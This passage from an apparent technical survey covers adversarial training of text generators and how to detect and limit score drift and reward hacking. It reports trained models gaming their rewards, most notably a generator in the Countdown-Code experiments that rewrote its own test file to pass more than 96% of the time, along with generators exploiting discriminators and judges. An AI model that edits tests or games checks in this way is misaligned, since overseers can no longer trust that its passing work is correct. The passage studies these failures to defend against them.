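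They trained this system, ScratchGAN, on EMNLP2017 News, with about 300,000 sentences, and on WikiText-103, with almost four million sentences from Wikipedia. On the news sentences, ScratchGAN reached a Fréchet distance of 0.015, compared with 0.084 for a version of SeqGAN with a reward at every word and no likelihood training. These distances use a different embedding network from Semeniuta and colleagues, so they are not comparable with theirs. The results are also strong evidence against the complaint that GANs depend on a lucky run. In 50 runs with different random seeds, none collapsed, and the average distance was 0.018 with a standard deviation of 0.0008.

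ScratchGAN also had a slightly better Fréchet distance than likelihood training on both collections. It did worse on the language-model scores, with a perplexity of 154 on the news sentences, compared with 42 for likelihood training. A perplexity of 42 is equivalent to choosing the next word from 42 equally likely ones.

ScratchGAN and the likelihood-trained model each won on the measure that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues had used to select it. They saved ScratchGAN every 1,000 steps and kept the version with the best Fréchet distance on validation data. They chose the likelihood-trained model by its perplexity, which likelihood training also minimises directly. The results suggest that a discriminator reward alone can make a small generator perform roughly as well as one trained by likelihood. Neither system wrote well, and one ScratchGAN sentence ends "our job quickly learn the shape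 and get on that way".

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also tried to judge training progress from the discriminator's probabilities. This failed because a discriminator could give a useful signal as long as its scores for real and generated text differed, even if those scores were far from 1 for real text and 0 for generated text.

### ColdGANs: training on more probable text

In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) report the first sentence-generating GANs to beat likelihood training on the quality-diversity curve. Their generator and discriminator both started from T5-small, a pre-trained model with 60 million parameters.

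The first experiment tested what a discriminator learns from text sampled at different temperatures. The task was summarising news articles, and the table gives the average probability each discriminator assigned to a summary being written by a human.

| Generated summaries used in training | Human summaries | Generated, temperature 0 | Generated, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
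| Temperature 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Temperatures 0, 1 and infinity | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A discriminator trained in the usual way, on samples at temperature 1, scores the generator's greedy summaries almost as high as human ones. The reward is therefore least reliable on the kind of text that summarisers normally produce, which is greedy or close to it. The same weakness could affect SCST, which uses the greedy text's score as its baseline. If a sampled summary received the average score of 0.23 and the greedy one the average of 0.76, the sampled summary's advantage would be log(0.23/0.76), or −1.2, although a machine wrote both. Such updates would push the generator towards its greedy output and reduce diversity, but Scialom and colleagues did not test SCST.

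Their remedy is to sample at a low temperature, such as 0.2, and to train the discriminator on those samples too. They then weight each sample's update to the generator to correct for the changed sampling. A summary with a probability of 0.02 under the generator and 0.08 under low-temperature sampling gets a weight of one quarter. On average, the weights restore the ordinary policy gradient for a given discriminator, so any improvement should come from less noisy updates or from a discriminator that is better at judging the relevant text. Another version mostly uses nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of words that holds most of the probability.

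The table shows results for writing questions about passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and for summarising CNN and Daily Mail articles. BART is a larger pre-trained model with 400 million parameters.

| Training | Questions, BLEU-4 | Summaries, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| T5, likelihood | 19.65 | 40.37 |
| T5, adversarial at temperature 1 | 18.84 | 36.42 |
| T5, adversarial at temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 40.74 |
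| T5, adversarial, mostly nucleus sampling | 20.55 | 40.61 |
| BART, likelihood | 22.68 | 40.90 |
| BART, adversarial, mostly nucleus sampling | 23.05 | 41.12 |

The gains over likelihood training were small but probably not due to chance, since the standard deviation in BLEU-4 across ten runs of the T5 nucleus version was below 0.09. The gains were larger for longer questions, as one would expect if adversarial training reduces exposure bias. On EMNLP2017 News, the colder versions beat likelihood training along the whole curve of BLEU against self-BLEU.

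The discriminator reward made BART's questions more fluent, with no clear sign that it made them more relevant or answerable. Three professional English speakers rated the questions from 1 to 5. Adversarial training raised BART's fluency score from 3.80 to 4.36, well above the 3.66 for human questions. Relevance hardly changed, from 4.43 to 4.45, and answerability fell slightly, from 4.11 to 4.01, compared with 4.22 for human questions.

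### Learning to reason from expert answers

Large language models trained since late 2025 allow a cleaner test. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on problems with known answers, but did not use an answer checker in the reward. They call the method Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO).

The same language model plays both the generator and the discriminator, which is called the critic. The generator reasons about a question and then answers it. The critic sees the question, the generator's answer and an expert's answer, without being told which answer is whose. It also reasons, then picks the answer it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake. If it would pick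 correctly with probability $q$, its average reward for picking is $q$, so it should declare a tie whenever $q$ is below 0.55. The generator gets a reward of 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

These rewards don't explicitly include correctness, but on these problems, resembling an expert's answer is nearly the same as being correct. If the experts are always right, a wrong answer has zero probability under the human distribution, and therefore a density ratio of zero. A correct answer may be identical to the expert's, and then the critic can only guess or declare a tie. The critic also has little style to judge by, because it sees the answer without the reasoning that led to it.

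Cai and colleagues used two tasks with checkable answers. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, for example 48/(19 − (11 + 6)). DeepMath contains about 103,000 varied mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The "probability reward" is based on how probable the expert's answer becomes after the model's own reasoning.

| Task and model size | Before training | Likelihood training | Probability reward | RARO | Reward from a checker |
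|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 2.2 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

RARO outperforms every method that doesn't use a checker and comes close to the method that does on Countdown, where an answer is much easier to verify than to find. On DeepMath, where verifying an answer often means solving the problem, RARO scores 7 to 10 points lower than the method with a checker.

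The comparison with likelihood training slightly favors RARO. Its models could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, while the likelihood-trained models learned to give the expert's answer directly, so part of the gain may come from reasoning itself. The probability reward also trains the model to reason, so it is a fairer comparison on DeepMath. RARO leads it there by 3.6, 6.0 and 8.2 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Each accuracy has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the lead is uncertain for the smallest model and fairly secure for the largest.

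Cai and colleagues do not report a correlation between the critic's reward and accuracy during training. The best evidence that the reward tracked correctness comes from a knockout tournament after training. The generator writes 16 answers to a DeepMath problem, the critic compares them in pairs, and the winner of the last pair is the final answer. This raised accuracy from 41.6% to 53.6% for the smallest model and from 57.8% to 68.4% for the largest. A critic that chose at random would have left accuracy unchanged. But the tournament tests only the finished critic, and earlier versions might have ranked the same answers differently.

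Cai and colleagues saw the rewards of both the generator and the critic oscillate during training on poetry, where no program can check the result. They note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages of training. This is a form of score drift, though they did not measure it on fixed texts. GPT-5 preferred the largest model's poems to published human ones 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after likelihood training, which is a large gain as judged by another language model.

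In the mathematics experiments, Cai and colleagues did use a checker to select, for every method, the version of the model that did best on validation problems. The choice of version can matter, because on Countdown a 3-billion-parameter model improved at first and then got worse, both with RARO and with a checker as the reward.

### Rewarding the expert's reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a discriminator on the reasoning as well as the answer. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behavior. In their adversarial version, the discriminator gives each token a probability $D$ of belonging to good reasoning, and the reward is the average log odds across the response's tokens.

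They expected a discriminator that only separated expert text from generated text to learn style. They therefore labeled a generated response positive if its final answer matched the expert's and negative otherwise. The remaining negatives were expert reasoning with errors inserted. Both groups contain expert-style and generated text, so style predicts the label poorly.

The experiments compared the learned reward with likelihood training on the expert reasoning. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU-Pro (mostly scientific questions) and MedReason (clinical reasoning). The learned reward had three versions, which scored the last token, every fifteenth token or every token. It did better than likelihood training in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, but only when the best version is chosen for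 each combination.

Accuracy depended heavily on how many tokens the discriminator scored. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 70.1% of questions correctly after likelihood training. With the learned reward, it reached 85.8% when the discriminator scored only the last token, 78.8% when it scored every fifteenth token and 38.4% when it scored every token. Scoring only the last token was best in seven of the nine combinations. Scoring more tokens should make it easier to credit the right step, but it also gives the generator more scores to exploit and makes the training signal noisier.

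As with RARO, the clearest sign that the reward reflects correctness comes from using it to choose among finished responses. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points. The discriminator could also locate the first faulty step with up to 86.1% accuracy. But the reward tracks correctness partly because of how the discriminator is trained. It learns to score generated responses high based on whether their final answers match the expert's, which is a correctness check whenever the expert is right. The gains are therefore good evidence for this mixed reward but weaker evidence for a discriminator that learns only who wrote a text.

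### Which explanations have been tested

The most obvious difference between the systems of 2018 and those of 2025 is that the later ones use pre-trained models. But in the T5 experiments, ordinary adversarial training still did worse than likelihood training on all three tasks despite pre-training, though that model was tiny by current standards. RARO's lead over the probability reward grew with model size, which suggests that a capable critic matters. But the generator and critic share one model, so the generator grew too.

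Prompts were not enough either, since two of the three T5 tasks had them, but they do change what counts as success. A model that gives the same correct answer to a mathematics problem every time is fully accurate, whereas a sentence generator that repeats itself fails the temperature sweep. Accuracy does not measure diversity, so the gains in accuracy don't overturn the results of Caccia and colleagues. Captioning falls between these two cases, and there the discriminator reward slightly raised both vocabulary and semantic scores.

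When de Masson d'Autume and colleagues added ScratchGAN's components one at a time, increasing the batch size improved Fréchet distance the most, followed by regularisation, which keeps the discriminator from memorising its training text. RARO also uses large batches, of 1,024 answers, but Cai and colleagues did not vary the size.

They did remove other parts of the method, one at a time, from the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath.

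| Version of RARO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3% |
| Separate models for generator and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic does not reason | 35.9% |
| Critic does not train on past answers | 35.4% |

The two smallest drops could be chance. The uncertainty of about 2 points comes from resampling the test questions, so it excludes variation between training runs, which Semeniuta and colleagues found to be large for GANs. The three biggest drops are more convincing, especially because two came with visible failures. Without reasoning, the critic output a tie every time. Without past answers, its reward began to swing after about 300 steps, apparently because the generator cycled through old tricks that the critic no longer detected.

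Earlier experiments found little benefit in reusing previously generated text. ScratchGAN did no better when it trained against earlier versions of its models, and removing the store of past samples from the T5 nucleus version lowered BLEU-4 only from 20.55 to 20.52. That store supplied just 1% of the discriminator's examples, whereas past answers make up half of the critic's examples in RARO.

Chi and colleagues' smallest Qwen student also did better with a pairwise loss, which fits the benefit of showing the discriminator the expert's answer alongside the generator's. It is still unclear how much it helps to compare several of the generator's own answers to the same question. RARO samples 16 answers per question and subtracts their average reward, but Cai and colleagues did not try another baseline. In the distillation runs of Cui and colleagues, doubling the group from eight to 16 barely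 helped.

The critic's reasoning may also explain why RARO improved accuracy and the program-repair discriminator of Damani and colleagues did not. Without a reasoning critic, RARO scored 35.9% on DeepMath, about the same as likelihood training at 35.7%. But the two studies used different tasks, and a repaired program contains many more stylistic cues than a short mathematical answer. An experiment that let the program-repair discriminator reason, and changed nothing else, would separate the two explanations.

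## How can drift and reward hacking be detected and limited?

Five measurements, taken at every saved checkpoint, can usually distinguish improvements in the text from score drift and reward hacking. Each measurement has some precedent, but none of the studies described so far reports all five for one training run.

1. Score a fixed probe, a set of texts that never changes, with the current discriminator.
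2. Within the probe, compare the discriminator's ranking of several captions for the same picture with an independent ranking.
3. Score the generator's latest texts with discriminators from other checkpoints and other training runs.
4. Track the length, vocabulary and repetition of the latest texts.
5. Have people rate a sample of them.

The probe texts are fixed, so any change in their scores comes from the discriminator. Measurements on the latest texts track changes in the generator.

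### Building the probe

Dognin and colleagues scored one human caption for each test picture, so several explanations for the drift remain possible. Scoring other kinds of text would help rule some of them out.

| Texts in the probe | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Human captions of training pictures and of unseen pictures | The two groups' scores move apart | The discriminator is memorizing its training captions |
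| Human captions attached to the wrong picture | Scores rise towards 0.5 | It no longer separates matching captions from mismatched ones |
| Faulty captions from early in the generator's training | Scores rise again later | It has forgotten old failures |
| Malformed captions, such as "woman tennis racket court court" | Scores rise above those of human captions | It has a weakness that the generator could exploit |

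Testing the discriminator on the malformed captions can reveal a weakness before the generator learns to exploit it.

A caption's score can also change for a good reason, because the optimal score depends on how often the generator writes that caption. If all the negatives are generated, the caption's log odds should fall by the same amount as its log probability under the generator rises. The generator can compute this probability for any caption. If "a woman playing tennis on a court" becomes four times as probable, its log odds should fall by log 4, or 1.39. The log odds should fall by the same amount under the captioning loss if people hardly ever write the caption for other pictures.

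A much larger change, or one in the opposite direction, points to another cause, such as overfitting or a correction of early overconfidence. This check follows from the formula and is not a published test, and real discriminators will fit the formula only roughly. The check is little help with long responses because their probabilities can differ by enormous factors.

### Four captions of one photograph

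Suppose people rank four captions of the tennis photograph by how well they describe it, and the discriminator scores each caption early and late in training. The scores here are invented.

| Caption | Rank by meaning | Early score (rank) | Late score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| female tennis player reaches back to swing at the ball | 1 | 0.8 (1) | 0.4 (3) |
| a woman playing tennis on a court | 2 | 0.6 (2) | 0.2 (4) |
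| male tennis player reaches back to swing at the ball | 3 | 0.2 (4) | 0.8 (1) |
| a giraffe reaches back to swing at the ball | 4 | 0.4 (3) | 0.6 (2) |

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings of $n$ items, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Early in training, only the two false captions have swapped places. The squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Late in training, every caption is two places away from its rank by meaning, so the squared differences add up to 16 and the correlation is 1 − 96/60 = −0.6. The mean score is 0.5 both times, so a plot of the mean would not show the drift.

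Suppose the greedy caption is "a woman playing tennis on a court" and the generator samples the caption about a male player. Early in training, the SCST advantage is log(0.2/0.6), or −1.10, which makes the false caption less probable. Late in training, it is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, which makes the same caption more probable.

One photograph is weak evidence, because a random ranking of its four captions has a one-in-six chance of giving a correlation of 0.8 or more. For random rankings, averaging over 500 photographs reduces the standard deviation of the correlation from 0.58 to 0.026. The probe's 2,000 captions never change, so people need to rate them only once. Using human ratings avoids relying on CLIPScore or a similar metric, which may rank acceptable captions badly.

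The correlation can fall even when the discriminator is working correctly, because a discriminator should lower the score of an accurate caption that the generator overuses. The log odds can show whether overuse explains the drop. The order of nearly equal scores also means little, so the spread of scores among the captions for each picture is worth recording.

The closest published example for text is *TextGAIL* (2020), which trained a text generator adversarially and tested the discriminator once, after training. The discriminator had to choose the sensible ending for a short story in the Story Cloze Test. It was right 79.1% of the time without training on that test, compared with 69.6% for a language model trained by likelihood. The discriminator had therefore learned something about which ending made sense, though much of that knowledge came from pre-training. Repeating such a test at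 every checkpoint would show whether adversarial training preserves that knowledge.

### Discriminators from other checkpoints and runs

A generator can learn to exploit the mistakes of the discriminator that trains it, but a discriminator from another run may not make the same mistakes. If a generator's average score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 under its own discriminator but stays at 0.5 under discriminators from three other runs, the generator is probably exploiting its own discriminator. If the score rises under all of them, the text may have improved, or the discriminators may share a weakness.

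The most thorough test of this idea used images. Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, held tournaments between saved generators and discriminators. In each match, a discriminator judged one batch of generated images and one of real images, and the generator won a point for every mistake the discriminator made. Without the real images, a discriminator could win every match by calling everything fake.

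A generator's tournament win rate is its average win rate against all the discriminators. Olsson and colleagues also used Glicko2, a rating system designed for games such as chess, which gives more credit for beating a strong opponent. Glicko2 ratings still tracked progress when they left out matches between distant checkpoints, but the win rate did not.

In a tournament among 20 checkpoints from a single run on photographs of house numbers, both measures tracked training progress about as well as a standard image-quality score. A larger tournament included checkpoints from several runs with different architectures and loss functions, and its ratings broadly agreed with the Fréchet distance. Discriminators could even judge images from a generator that was not a GAN, so they had learned more than the characteristics of the generators they were trained against.

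Olsson and colleagues also found some serious weaknesses:

- Each discriminator judged one image at a time, so a generator that repeated a few good images could do well.
- A discriminator need not reject something unlike any of its examples. Images that black rectangles covered almost entirely lost surprisingly little in the ratings.
- On a toy problem, the generator became nearly perfect after about 8,000 steps, and discriminators from later checkpoints stopped giving useful judgments. Discriminators that had trained against ten past generators kept their ability to judge older samples.

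The second weakness matters particularly for text because malformed or extremely long responses may be unlike anything in the discriminator's training data. Discriminators from other runs help only if they score such responses differently.

*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) applies part of this test to text. It evaluates discriminators on text from generators with a different random seed, and also when the architecture or training corpus changes. These generators were not trained on the discriminator's score, so the evaluation covers unfamiliar text but not reward hacking.

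A cross-check can also fail if the discriminator has memorized its real training examples, because it then rejects another generator's text simply for being new. To correct for this, *Generative Adversarial Forests for Better Conditioned Adversarial Learning* (2018), which tests two image GANs against each other's discriminators, adjusts the result using real images that neither had trained on. Human captions of unseen pictures would serve the same purpose.

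Another option is to train an extra discriminator alongside the original without using it to reward the generator. *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) compares the two discriminators' estimates of the distance between real and generated images. If the original's estimate is smaller, the original is missing a difference that it could have learned. This requires training a second discriminator, but the extra one can have a different design and reveal errors that the original shares with the generator.

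The evaluator also needs testing. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) scores a chatbot by how often it fools a separate evaluator, and points out that an evaluator giving random labels would make any chatbot look good. The paper therefore tests the evaluator on cases designed so that the correct error rate is known, and reports its average deviation from that rate. For example, if the "human" and "generated" examples were all really human, a sound evaluator should be right only half the time.

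Even a reliable evaluator may favor odd wording. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models* (2017), a discriminator correctly distinguished human email replies from generated ones 62.5% of the time. It ranked "Ya" above "Yes" and left "Thank you" out of its top replies. This ranking would make sense if the generator overused the common replies, but it doesn't mean that "Ya" is a better answer.

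### Simple statistics and human ratings

Length, vocabulary and repetition are very easy to measure. Tracking them would have revealed both the 1,300-token responses that a frozen discriminator encouraged in the GAD experiments and the "area area" captions that came from training on CLIP-based scores. But a generator can also collapse in ways that can't be detected by counting words.

Damani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 200 generated stories on 15 features, including tone, genre and pacing. For each feature, they then measured the total variation distance between the human and generated distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in share across all categories. For example, if a feature has only the categories "ominous" and "not ominous", and 10% of human stories and 50% of generated ones are ominous, the distance is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4.

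The difference between the average scores of human and generated examples is another easily computed warning sign. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a video generator against a frozen reward model and recorded both averages.

| Training step | Score of real videos | Score of generated videos | Imaging quality | Amount of motion | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 67.91 | 68.06 | 96.35 |
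| 500 | 0.554 | 0.753 | 67.07 | 54.17 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.540 | 0.781 | 64.23 | 27.78 | 97.59 |

The score gap between generated and real videos more than doubled, from 0.115 to 0.241, while image quality fell and the generated videos became much more static. Generated videos already scored higher before training, so the gap's growth is more informative than its sign. Consistency (last column) improved throughout, probably because a subject that barely moves is easy to keep consistent, so a single independent measure is not enough.

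Human ratings remain the final check, but a small sample cannot detect a small decline in quality. Even with 400 side-by-side comparisons, a preference rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Part of the sample should be random, and part should come from texts that the discriminator scores much higher than an independent measure does, since exploitation is most likely there. Raters should also see several outputs together, because they can't detect repetition across outputs from a single sentence.

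Raters can reach different results. Olsson and colleagues recall that one deep learning researcher could identify GAN images almost perfectly, although the same images fooled many crowd workers. Including texts from earlier checkpoints in each batch would show whether the raters' standards had changed.

### A reward that requires correctness

A discriminator reward can make text more human-like without making it more correct. Damani and colleagues address this with a method called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). It multiplies the discriminator's score by the result of a verifier, a check that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

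$$R(x,y) = V(x,y)\, D(\phi(y), x).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\phi$ selects the features of the response that the discriminator receives. The average reward equals the share of responses that pass, multiplied by the average discriminator score of those responses. The generator can raise this average by passing more often or by making its passing responses more human-like.

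Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks. The first column of percentages gives the starting performance.

| Task | What the verifier checks | Measure | Before | VARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing Python programs | Whether the program passes its tests | Accuracy | 50% | 65% |
| Writing stories | Whether a language model prefers the story to a human one | Win rate against human stories | 2% | 22% |
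| Arithmetic with a flawed verifier | Whether the solution passes tests that the generator can edit | True accuracy | 20% | 60% |

On program repair, training on the verifier alone reached about the same accuracy as VARL, but the generator tended to rewrite whole programs despite being prompted not to. VARL's edits were close in size to human ones. Training on the discriminator reward alone produced small edits but no gain in accuracy, so the gain must have come from the verifier and the human-like edits from the discriminator.

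For the stories, the "verifier" was Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and GPT-5.5 judged the final win rate with a different prompt. Training on the Gemini judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate than VARL, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost no human stories. Counting these features revealed the narrowing, which had not shown up in the second judge's win rate. VARL's stories stayed much closer to the human mix, but their win rate was 22%, still far below the 50% that would mean parity with people.

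The arithmetic task, Countdown-Code, asks for an expression that combines three or four given numbers into a target. The generator returns both its solution and the test file, so it can pass by rewriting the test. Training with only the test result as the reward produced hacked answers more than 96% of the time, with or without a penalty for diverging from the reference model. With VARL, the rate was 1%. It rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, and Damani and colleagues attribute the fall to the discriminator learning to recognize hacked answers as generated.

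The comparison with the penalty is less decisive than it looks, because the strongest penalty had a weight of only 0.01. At that weight, by the earlier formula, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the relative probability of a hacked answer by $e^{100}$ at the optimum. Such a weak penalty could hardly have stopped the hacking. A much stronger one might have stopped it but also hindered learning the task.

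VARL's success is also surprising because 10% of the demonstrations were themselves hacked. If only 1% of the generator's passing answers were hacked, an optimal discriminator would score those answers 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 0.91, and the generator would be rewarded for producing more of them. One possible reason this did not happen is that half of the discriminator's negatives came from a random sample of all the passing answers so far, which would have included hacked answers from around step 30. Damani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

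Multiplying the verifier and discriminator rewards also matters when the verifier is flawed. Suppose a hacked answer gets 1 from the verifier and 0.05 from the discriminator, while an honest but wrong answer gets 0 and 0.6. Adding the rewards gives the hacked answer 1.05 and the honest one 0.6. Multiplying them gives 0.05 and 0, so hacking gains little. In the experiments, adding worked about as well as multiplying for program repair, but clearly worse for Countdown-Code.

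Unlike an ordinary verifier reward, VARL requires human demonstrations and a second model that must be trained. It also gives no signal on a prompt when every answer fails. Damani and colleagues report that engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

### Slowing the discriminator down

Updating the discriminator more slowly keeps it from rejecting everything the generator produces and gives the generator a steadier reward. The best-documented update schedule comes from *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, though its generator produces chords to accompany a live melody, not text.

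The reward sums a score for how well the chords fit the melody, penalties for breaking certain rules, and $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's score. For the first 200 generator updates, the discriminator trains once every five updates. After that, it trains only when the average discriminator reward over the last three updates exceeds 1, which for a single accompaniment means $D$ is above 0.63. Over 1,000 generator updates, the discriminator trained 67 times, including 40 times during the first 200.

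In the table, harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the current chord. Diversity estimates the number of distinct chord patterns.

| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Other rewards, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| With the slowly updated discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| The same, but the discriminator also receives the melody | 0.467 | 23.5 |
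| Human accompaniments | 0.727 | 27.9 |

Without the discriminator, the generator repeated a few safe chords. Adding the discriminator recovered most of the lost diversity, and the gain was much larger than the variation across three random seeds. Twelve experienced musicians also rated the full system higher than an earlier one for how quickly it adapted and how much control it gave them. That comparison does not isolate the discriminator's effect, because the earlier system also had different training data.

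No experiment compares this schedule with regular updates, so the results support using the discriminator more than they support updating it slowly. When the researchers removed the rule-based penalties, the generator exploited the remaining rewards by producing invalid chord sequences, even with occasional discriminator updates. More frequent updates might have caught this.

The 80% accuracy limit in Damani and colleagues' VARL is a similar safeguard. Laban and colleagues instead retrain their discriminator whenever they have enough new examples, regardless of its accuracy. This schedule is simpler, but it can strengthen the discriminator when the generator is already failing to fool it, and it can't retrain sooner if the generator suddenly starts exploiting it.

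Su and colleagues did the opposite and updated their reward model five to ten times for every generator update, because their video generator could move beyond the reward model's reliable range within a few hundred updates. The generator also received a gradient directly from the reward model instead of one score per sample. The right update rate therefore depends on whether the more urgent problem is that scores no longer distinguish good attempts from bad ones or that the generator has already moved beyond the discriminator's reliable range.

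### Restricting what the discriminator receives

Giving a discriminator less information can stop it from relying on length or formatting. Damani and colleagues found that showing it short story descriptions instead of the full text steadied training and led to a higher verifier reward. For program repair, the restriction only removed the generator's reasoning, which the human examples did not have.

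The music experiment illustrates the same principle. A discriminator that received only the chords led to better harmony and more diversity than one that also received the melody, possibly because the extra information made training pairs easier to memorize. Withholding the melody worked because a separate reward already measured whether the chords fitted it. Similarly, a captioning discriminator that didn't receive the photograph would need a separate reward for how well the caption matched it, or fluent captions of the wrong picture would be rewarded.

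Restricting the discriminator's input prevents it from exploiting the features that are removed, but also from detecting faults in them. Monitoring statistics should therefore include whatever the discriminator no longer receives, such as the length of the full story. The story descriptions also require another language model, whose mistakes become part of the reward.

### When no verifier exists

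Usually no program can check whether a caption, chat response or poem is correct. Several partial remedies remain, each with drawbacks.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving the reference model | The generator moves to text that the discriminator scores unreliably | It also holds back useful changes |
| CIDEr in the reward | Captions lose touch with the human references | It needs references and reduces vocabulary |
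| Mismatched captions as negatives | The discriminator ignores the photograph | They shift the target away from the human distribution |
| Persistent negatives, as in Ma and colleagues | The discriminator forgets past failures | They bias the reward towards correcting outdated faults |

A language model can replace the verifier, as Gemini did for the stories, but its judgments are then open to reward hacking too. A narrower check is safer where one is available. For captions, it could test whether the objects mentioned appear in the picture, which would reduce one kind of error but not show whether the caption is good overall.

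Su and colleagues suggest two further remedies, so far tested only on video. Their reward model learns to rank good real videos above poor real ones, so a video can't score highly just by looking real. For text, the equivalent would be to include badly written human captions among the negatives. Someone would have to label these captions, and their effect would depend on which faults they contain.

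They also stop rewarding the generator once its score reaches that of a matching real video. If $\ell$ is the reward model's raw score, this part of the generator's loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \ell(\text{real}) - \ell(\text{generated})\big).$$

Su and colleagues limit reward hacking by penalizing a generated video only when it scores below a real one. If the real video scores 3, a generated video that scores 2 has a loss of 1, and any score of 3 or more has a loss of zero, so a score of 10 brings no further benefit. A bad video can still reach the real video's score if the reward model misjudges it, so they also keep the generated videos' internal features close to those of real ones.

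Updating the reward model without these safeguards did not prevent collapse. In one run, the average of six video-quality measures rose from 81.38 before training to 83.60 at step 300, then fell to 73.42 by step 750. The full method reached 84.05 at step 600. Stopping the run without safeguards at step 300 would have achieved most of the full method's improvement.

Early stopping needs no verifier and no change to the reward, but it needs an independent measure of quality and regular checkpoints. The highest score on that measure will slightly overestimate the chosen checkpoint's quality, because some of its lead will be due to luck. The final human ratings should therefore use prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint.
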